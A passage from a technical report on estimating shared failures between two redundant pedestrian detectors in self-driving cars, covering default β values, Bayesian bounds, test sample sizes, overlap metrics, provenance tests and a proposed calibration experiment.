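A difference in sensors is a good reason to assume a β below 1 for misses caused by fog, because a radar can detect a person in fog that blinds a camera, whether or not labeling records exist. It is a weaker reason for misses caused by labels. If labelers drew boxes on camera images and the developer trained the radar's model on the same boxes, a pedestrian without a box would be unlabeled in both training sets. A different architecture is a weaker reason to lower β than a different sensor, since it reduced joint errors on ImageNet by 15% at most.

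The strict default could also make cars less safe. A carmaker that gets no credit for a second detector may leave it out. If the true β is 30%, doing so raises the number of missed pedestrians from 305 to 1,000 per 100,000. To avoid this, a safety requirement can specify two detectors whatever the value of β. The carmaker would use β = 1 when it claims a failure rate and a best estimate when it compares designs. Under the strict default, the second channel still protects against a failed computer.

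Buyers can also complain that the high default penalizes them for their suppliers' secrecy. If one supplier will not open its files, two separate detectors may get the same β as a pair that shares everything. The assessor cannot tell the two pairs apart, so the high default is justified for both. Buyers should still have a way to avoid it, and a confidential comparison of the suppliers' files by an independent party provides one. The high default also gives buyers a reason to write that comparison into the contract before labeling starts.

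These objections support giving credit for partial evidence, but not using 5% or 10% for a pair about which nothing is known. Ferson and colleagues note that components from the same vendor, or with the same repair history, may be closer to perfect dependence than to independence.

### Defaults for partly known histories

An assessor often knows something about a pair even when its records are incomplete. The following defaults are illustrative and do not come from any standard. They give a value for β₀, the β of a pair that shares its image source, pre-trained model, labelers and guideline.

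| What the evidence shows | β₀ |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the suppliers' names | 100% |
| The detectors have different architectures and did not start from the same trained network | 80%, provisionally |
| Someone has measured β for comparable detectors that share all their data | The upper end of the measured range |

The first row is strict because two suppliers can sell the same model under different names. Kim and colleagues compared models from Google and Writer that seemed unrelated but made closely matching errors.

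The 80% in the second row is rounded up from 77%, the top of the range for ImageNet classifiers with different architectures. It comes from photographs of animals and objects, so an assessor should replace it as soon as there are results for pedestrian detectors. Assuming 80% instead of 100% also makes little difference, since it lowers the number of pedestrians missed by both detectors from 1,000 to 800 per 100,000.

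Dividing the records by kind of pedestrian is safer than lowering β in proportion to the share of labels with complete records, because the undocumented labels may be concentrated in a rare group.

Suppose records prove that the two detectors' labels for adults on foot were made separately, but no such records exist for wheelchair users and people on scooters. The first group accounts for 0.6 points of each detector's 1% miss rate, and the second for the other 0.4. With a β of 19.5% for the first group and 100% for the second, both detectors miss the same 520 or so pedestrians in every 100,000. Of those, 400 are in the undocumented group, even though it may contain only a small share of the labels. A developer could then see that finding the records or replacing the labels for that group would help most.

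### When β itself is uncertain

An assessor might prefer to put a probability on hidden sharing. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the detectors are as separate as their suppliers claim, with a β of 19.5%, and a 10% chance that they contain the same model. The expected number of joint misses per 100,000 is

0.9 × 201 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 281

A 10% chance of hidden sharing therefore raises the expected joint misses by 40%, but the 10% is hard to justify. If that chance could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, the expected joint misses range from 241 to 600.

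*A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) proposes a method for such ranges. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes what seems likely before any data, and updates it as data arrive. When joint failures are rare, the prior can determine the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a system of four components had 36 recorded failure events, none of which affected all four. The estimated share of events that affect all four was 0.1% with one published prior and 2.5% with a prior that treated every outcome alike.

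Troffaes and colleagues instead use a whole set of priors and report the lowest and highest results. For a pair with no prior information, the share of failure events that affect both channels starts anywhere between 0 and 100%, so the upper end agrees with the Fréchet bound. After N failure events, n of which affected both channels, the upper limit is

(n + s) / (N + s)

The learning parameter, s, is the number of single misses that halves the upper limit from 100% when there are no joint misses. Troffaes and colleagues find values from 1 to 10 reasonable. With s = 10 and no joint misses, ten single misses reduce the limit to 50%, and 90 reduce it to 10%. A 10% share of joint misses corresponds to a β of about 18%, because each joint miss counts as a miss by both detectors.

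In another example, with invented but realistic numbers, two power lines supply a group of customers. National statistics suggest that 10% to 20% of failure events affect both lines, which corresponds to a β of 18% to 33%. In 12 years, this pair had eight failures that affected one line and three that affected both. The method gives a β of roughly 36% to 41%, higher than the range based on national statistics.

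The method is a good way to lower β from 1, but only if the recorded misses are a fair sample. If the test labels leave out half-hidden pedestrians, joint misses of those pedestrians appear in neither n nor N, and the upper limit still falls as single misses of other pedestrians accumulate.

### A rule for "unknown" answers

An "unknown" answer should count as "shared" in the illustrative data score. It earns no points and leaves the category unproven, so β cannot fall below the limit L. If "unknown" led to a lower β than a proven overlap, a supplier could improve its score by losing its records. Suppliers would still have a reason to disclose an overlap, because they can remove one they know about.

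*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes similar rules for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. A safeguard gets credit only when evidence shows that it works under realistic failure, and an unresolved question never counts as safe. These rules apply to a second detector because it is a safeguard against the first one's misses. Srivastava has not tested whether the rules lead to better decisions.

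If the assessor has ruled out that both detectors contain the same model, L should be β₀, because the worst remaining possibility when records are missing is that the detectors share every source, labeler and guideline. If the detectors might contain the same model, or if nobody can support a β₀ below 1, both L and β₀ should be 1.

### The two detectors without labeling records

Once their suppliers have removed every overlap, the Hamburg and Turin detectors earn 35 points if their records are complete. Suppose supplier B's labeling company has closed and deleted its files, so nobody can say who drew the boxes for detector B or where its guideline came from. Detector A's records are complete, but showing that the two are separate requires both histories, so the pair loses 5 points for labelers and 10 for guidelines.

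The table shows β and, in brackets, the number of pedestrians per 100,000 that both detectors miss.

| Treatment | β₀ = 30% | β₀ = 80% | β₀ = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records, 35 points | 19.5% (201) | 52% (522) | 65% (651) |
| Labeling records missing, 20 points, no limit | 24% (246) | 64% (641) | 80% (800) |
| Labeling records missing, L = β₀ | 30% (305) | 80% (800) | 100% (1,000) |

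The β₀ of 30% came from invented numbers, so a real assessor could not use the first column without measurements to support it. If the assessor has proof that the models differ, the provisional 80% applies, and losing one company's files raises the expected joint misses from 522 to 800. Otherwise, the pair gets the same failure rate as a single detector.

The top row shows that β₀ matters even with perfect records. If nobody has measured β₀ and the assessor assumes 100%, two detectors with every category proven still have a β of 65%. Records can show that the detectors' histories were separate, but not how much that separation helps.

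If the files cannot be recovered, the carmaker can pay an audited company to relabel detector B's images from scratch under a new guideline, then have the supplier retrain the model on the new labels alone. This would return the pair to the top row. Relabeling only the rare kinds of pedestrian would cost less, but it would still be unknown who labeled the rest.

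## Can tests for shared errors stand in for missing records?

A test can stand in for missing records if it measures β directly. An assessor runs both detectors on the same pedestrians and counts how many of one detector's misses the other repeats. The count includes the effect of shared data, labelers and guidelines, whether or not anybody recorded them. But good detectors miss few pedestrians, so the assessor needs many encounters to get a useful estimate.

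Other tests check a model's behavior or weights for signs that it shares training data or an ancestor with another model. They can reveal an overlap, but a negative result doesn't rule one out.

### How many misses are enough?

Suppose detector A misses 29 pedestrians and detector B detects all of them. If B missed 10% of the pedestrians that A misses, the chance of it detecting all 29 would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. The assessor can therefore be 95% confident that B misses at most 10% of them. The same limit applies to β, because β excludes shared misses that coincide by chance.

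In general, with no repeats, the number of misses needed is

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − β)

The table gives n for three values of β, and the number of encounters that would produce that many misses on average.

| To show that β is at most | Misses by A, if B repeats none | Misses by A, if B repeats one | Encounters if A misses 1% (no repeats) | Encounters if A misses 1 in 100,000 (no repeats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
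| 30% | 9 | 14 | 900 | 900,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 2,900 | 2.9 million |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 29,900 | 29.9 million |

A realistic pair of detectors would probably fail the nine-miss test. The Hamburg and Turin detectors had an illustrative β of 19.5% and repeated about 20% of each other's misses after the suppliers had removed every overlap. Such a pair has only a 13% chance of getting through nine misses without a repeat. It would need roughly 125 misses to have about an 80% chance of showing that its β is below 30%.

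Better detectors make the test harder because they produce fewer misses to count. Counting repeats also takes almost as many encounters as testing the pair as a whole. For two detectors that each miss 1%, showing that β is at most 1% takes 29,900 encounters. Showing directly that both detectors miss the same person at most once in 10,000 encounters takes about 29,960 encounters with no joint miss.

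Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, reach the same conclusion for fatal accidents. They estimate that directly proving better-than-human safety would take at least 1.5 trillion labeled video frames, which would cost more than €1 trillion to label. With two fully independent detectors, 52 million frames could be enough. An error correlation of 0.01 would raise that to about 37 billion, and proving that the correlation is low enough would take about as many frames as direct proof.

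The misses also have to be independent of each other. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 60 frames of a pedestrian who is in view for two seconds. If both detectors miss that person in every frame, the assessor has one repeated miss, not 60 independent ones. Larger clusters widen the margin of error, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) shows for text. With 400 texts, a measured rate of 90% and a modest correlation within each cluster, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for clusters of 10 texts and 9.3 points for clusters of 50. Filming more pedestrians is therefore better than filming the same ones for longer.

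### Measures of overlap

Researchers report overlap in several ways, and the same pair of detectors can look nearly independent or almost identical depending on the measure. The table compares pairs in which each detector misses 1% of pedestrians.

| Measure | Independent | β = 10% | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of one detector's misses that the other repeats | 1% | 10.8% | 100% |
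| Joint misses divided by misses by either detector | 0.5% | 5.7% | 100% |
| Raw agreement (both right or both wrong) | 98.02% | 98.22% | 100% |
| Coverage (at least one right) | 99.99% | 99.89% | 99% |
| Certainty (both right) | 98.01% | 98.11% | 99% |
| Redundancy effectiveness | 100% | 90.1% | 0% |

Raw agreement is the least useful measure because two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree on at least 81% of inputs by chance, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* points out. The second row adapts a measure from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which divides the number of cases where two models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. At β = 10%, the second row's value is about half the first row's, so an assessor should not enter it as β.

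Error consistency, another common measure, equals the error correlation φ when two models are equally accurate. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that it is then also the probability that one model copies the other's answer instead of answering independently. For rare misses, this probability is close to β. They recommend recalculating error consistency on many random resamples of the test results to see how much it varies. Even with 400 test images, the resulting 95% interval can be 0.2 wide.

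Error consistency can also wrongly suggest that good detectors fail independently. If one detector makes no errors during the test and the other makes some, their error consistency is 0, the same value as for independent detectors. A detector that misses 1% of pedestrians has a 13% chance of missing none in 200 encounters.

### Results from a driving simulator

Fumio Machida's group at the University of Tsukuba uses coverage and certainty to describe systems with several models. Coverage is the share of inputs that at least one model gets right:

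Cov = 1 − (inputs that every model gets wrong) / (all inputs)

Certainty is the share that all of them get right:

Cer = 1 − (inputs that at least one model gets wrong) / (all inputs)

These definitions treat an image as wrong if the model makes any mistake in it. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, October 2026) changed them to count objects. Suppose both detectors find the first of three objects in an image, only one finds the second, and neither finds the third. Coverage and certainty are both 0 under the old definitions, but 2/3 and 1/3 respectively under the new ones.

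They tested all 21 pairs of seven detectors on images from CARLA, a driving simulator. The last column, calculated from their results, is the average share of one detector's errors that the other repeats, 2(1 − Cov) / (2 − Cov − Cer).

| Pair | Coverage | Certainty | Errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 0.929 | 0.678 | 36% |
| FCOS and YOLOv11n | 0.928 | 0.721 | 41% |
| RetinaNet and FCOS | 0.913 | 0.749 | 51% |
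| SSD and YOLOv5n | 0.842 | 0.702 | 69% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 0.855 | 0.768 | 77% |

The first pair has the highest coverage of all 21, and SSD with YOLOv5n has the lowest. The two YOLO models, from one design family, repeat more of each other's errors than SSD and YOLOv5n do, but their coverage is slightly higher because they make fewer errors. An assessor therefore needs both the coverage and the measure of shared errors.

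Adding one different model raised coverage about as much as adding four cameras. With YOLOv8n alone, adding four cameras within 60 cm of the first raised coverage from 0.806 to 0.903. Adding RT-DETR while keeping one camera raised it to 0.904.

These figures are not values of β for the two pedestrian detectors. They include false alarms, and the new coverage counts one detector's false alarm as corrected if the other detector does not also raise it, even though a car that brakes on either detector's signal would still brake. The metrics also average over images, so missing the only person in one image counts ten times as much as missing one of ten people in another. For the braking system, an assessor should count missed pedestrians separately.

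The CARLA simulator has the advantage of generating the correct boxes from the scene itself, so no labeling company can leave a pedestrian out. Nagao and Machida caution that they have not shown their results hold for other datasets.

### How much of the benefit survives?

Redundancy effectiveness compares the actual benefit of a second channel with the benefit it would bring if failures were independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, define it as

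(actual gain in reliability) / (gain expected if failures were independent)

For two equally good detectors that can each trigger the brakes, this works out to 1 − φ.

Nogueira and colleagues had 12 language models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time, a vote among three 90%, and a vote among five 91%. Effectiveness was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five, but only 0.27 and 0.24 when one model wrote all the programs. Even the best pair of models scored 97%, slightly below the best single model's 98%.

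They also compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail 6 of 30 tests, chance predicts 6 × 6 / 30 = 1.2 shared failures. Three shared failures would be about 2 standard deviations above that, close to the study's average of 2.0 for ordinary tests. For edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the average was 3.4. If detectors behave similarly, a test on ordinary street scenes would underestimate how often they fail together in difficult ones.

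Errors can also share a cause even when they overlap little. The team inspected about 650 faulty programs and found one problem where 34 programs had failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because of the same mistake in reasoning. Similarly, two detectors could have learned the same bad rule about hidden pedestrians but miss different people in a small test, because other details of each image also affect the result.

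### Looking for shared training data

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It works because models often behave differently on examples they were trained on. Park and Kang (2020), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models*, applied it to object detectors without access to their internals. They drew each detector's predicted boxes on an empty image, then used a second model to judge from the drawing whether the original photograph had been in the training data.

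The signal from one record is often weak, so dataset inference combines the signals from many. To find out whether detector A was trained on supplier B's images, a tester would compare A's behavior on those images with its behavior on similar images that A was not trained on. A clear difference suggests that B's images were in A's training data. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) explains that the comparison images must come from the same distribution as B's. If B's images were sunny and the comparison images rainy, the tester could mistake the effect of the weather for a sign of training.

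Such mistakes are common in practice. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three methods on 25 language models, and only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. One method falsely indicated that all three sizes of a model had trained on two sets of questions, which the model's published training record contradicts. The same method missed a set of medical exam questions in every medical model tested. They conclude that statistical detection cannot yet replace transparent records.

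Some methods do not need a matching unseen set. In *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025), the tester trains reference models on the disputed dataset and checks whether the suspect model behaves more like them or like versions not trained on it. *idSCD* (2026) uses a model's internals to identify its training datasets, but warns that the results are statistical evidence, not definitive proof.

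The bigger limitation for an assessor is that these methods detect only shared records. If two suppliers used different images but the same labelers or labeling guideline, a perfect dataset-inference test would find no shared images, but the detectors could still miss the same half-hidden pedestrians.

### Looking for a common ancestor

Model provenance tests check whether one model derives from another, for example through fine-tuning. They could reveal that two suppliers sell the same model under different names, or that they built their models from the same pre-trained network.

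*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only a model's answers. The test gives a suspect model and its possible parent short random prompts and counts how often both choose the same next word or word fragment. It then checks whether the suspect matches the possible parent significantly more often than any of several unrelated models. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real ones. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a newer method, reports 89% for the older test in its own comparison.

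Heavy fine-tuning can hide a relationship between models, and Nikolić and colleagues note that a negative result may only mean the test used too few prompts. Similar training data can also produce a false positive, but this is still a useful warning for an assessor because similar data is itself a coupling factor. Kim and colleagues found closely matching errors in models from Google and Writer. These errors don't prove a common ancestor, but they are a reason to ask both suppliers for records.

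The test can be much more accurate with access to the weights. The order of the units inside a network's layers is arbitrary, so two networks that started from different random weights should not match unit by unit, but a fine-tuned copy keeps most of its parent's order. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, used this difference to compare 21 models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. The test also worked on a model whose further training used 37.5% as much text as the original training.

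However, Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if they started from separate random weights, even if both learned from the same data. To check their method, they trained two models on the same dataset with different starting weights and a different order of examples, and the test correctly treated them as independent in this sense. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test that needs only the suspect model's answers, likewise classifies two models as unrelated if they have similar training but no common ancestor.

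Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the two detectors contain the same model. A negative result from a test that finds 80% to 90% of such pairs and rarely raises false alarms would lower that chance to about 1% or 2%. In the earlier example, the expected number of joint misses would fall from 281 to between 210 and 218 per 100,000. But the result would not show whether the suppliers had used the same images, labelers or guideline. These tests compare language models, so someone would first have to adapt them to detectors and remeasure their error rates.

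| Test | What a positive result suggests | What is still possible after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Membership or dataset inference | One detector trained on the other's images | Undetected shared images, or the same labelers or guideline |
| Model provenance test | One model derives from the other, or both have the same ancestor | Separately started models that learned from the same data |
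| Counting repeated misses | The detectors fail together, for whatever reason | Joint misses in conditions that the test left out |

In the illustrative data score, a convincing positive result should change the answer about that kind of overlap to "no". A negative result from an inference or provenance test should leave an "unknown" answer unchanged. A direct count, by contrast, measures the outcome that the checklist is meant to estimate, so its upper limit could replace the default β, with no further deduction for separate data.

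### Misses that the test leaves out

A count of repeated misses applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose half of detector A's misses on the road happen at night, and detector B repeats 60% of those but only 5% of A's daytime misses. B then repeats 32.5% of A's misses on the road. If only 5% of A's misses in the test come from night scenes, B is expected to repeat about 8% of A's misses there.

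An assessor can avoid this by testing each dangerous condition separately. Showing that β is at most 10% in each of six conditions takes at least 174 misses instead of 29. Choosing difficult scenes makes misses easier to collect, but the assessor then has to weight the results by how often each condition occurs on the road.

The test labels must also come from people who did not label the training data and who follow a different guideline, because shared labeling errors can hide joint misses completely. Wrong labels can also create false joint misses. Suppose two independent detectors each miss 0.1% of pedestrians, and 0.1% of the test labels mark a pedestrian who isn't there. Neither detector will find the nonexistent pedestrians, so each appears to miss 0.2%, and about half of those misses appear to be shared.

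Label errors matter less when models make many real mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied 15 models that estimated unknown quantities, and found that their errors were strongly correlated. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the average error by only 5.3%, so bad answers were not the main reason for the correlation. When a detector rarely misses anyone, every apparent miss is worth checking because label errors could account for a larger share of them.

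Data from cars on the road can be misleading too. A car can record a disagreement when one detector finds a pedestrian and the other does not, but it records nothing when both miss the pedestrian. As the log grows, it will accumulate single misses but no joint ones, even if joint misses are frequent. Developers need an independent way to find the pedestrians both detectors missed, such as a lidar or a later frame in which the pedestrian is closer.

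### When a result expires

Retraining either detector invalidates the result. A supplier might fix 20 of the 29 misses and introduce 15 new ones, and the old test can't be used to tell whether the other detector shares the new ones. A new camera, a change in image processing or a move to another country can also change which pedestrians are hard to detect.

The assessor can't reuse the old test if the suppliers have received its images. Both may have trained on them, so a test with no repeated misses might show only that the detectors have learned those examples. Each new version needs a test with images that neither supplier has used. Nogueira and colleagues observe that any fixed selection of language models risks becoming outdated within months. The assessor should therefore record the exact version of both models and the conditions covered with each test result, and treat the result as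 expired when any of these change.

### An experiment to calibrate the checklist

Measured reductions in joint failures could replace the guessed points for separate sources, labelers and guidelines. An experiment to measure these reductions could follow Gottschalk and colleagues, who trained pairs of small networks, varying whether the two networks shared training images, architecture and the method for setting starting weights. They tried all eight combinations ten times each, on handwritten letters and on small photographs of animals and vehicles.

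Only separate images clearly reduced the error correlation, from 0.71 to about 0.58 on the letters and from about 0.74 to 0.65 on the photographs. However, the separate images were two halves of one collection, and the networks that used them were less accurate. The lower correlation brought no safety benefit, because the reported figures imply that both networks failed together on about 6.5% of letters whether or not they shared images, and that joint failures on the photographs rose from about 22% to 26%.

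An experiment for the checklist could replace their three factors with image source, labelers and guideline. It would need two image collections of equal size from different places, two labeling companies with no shared staff, and two guidelines by separate authors that both meet the safety requirement. Each company would label each collection under each guideline, producing eight training sets. Half of each company's staff would start with one guideline and half with the other, so that practice favors neither.

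The researchers would then train five detectors on each set, with the same architecture but different starting weights. This gives 40 detectors and 780 pairs:

| What differs between the two training sets | Pairs of detectors |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 |
| Only the source | 100 |
| Only the labelers | 100 |
| Only the guideline | 100 |
| Two of the three | 300 |
| All three | 100 |

The researchers would test all 40 detectors on the same images. A third company would label those images under a third guideline and use lidar or later frames to find people who are hard to see. The researchers would calculate β for each group, along with the rate of joint misses, to catch cases like the one with the photographs.

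The 80 pairs with identical training sets provide β₀. If their β were 60% and pairs with different sources had a β of 51%, separate sources would earn 15 points for reducing β by 15%. The pairs that differ in two or three ways would show whether the points can be added or whether the measures prevent some of the same misses.

Small effects would take a lot of data to measure. Suppose separate labelers are worth 5 points and lower β from 60% to 57%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 4,200 independent misses per group, or 420,000 encounters for detectors that miss 1%. About 1,100 misses would be enough for the 10 points given to guidelines. Using the same encounters for every pair should reduce these numbers, because differences in difficulty between encounters would then affect all the groups alike.

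Two guidelines are also too few to represent all those that suppliers might write. If half of all guidelines tell labelers to skip half-hidden pedestrians, two chosen at random will differ on that rule only half the time. The researchers would therefore need to repeat the experiment with several pairs of guidelines, and preferably several pairs of labeling companies, before an assessor could apply the average to suppliers who did not take part.
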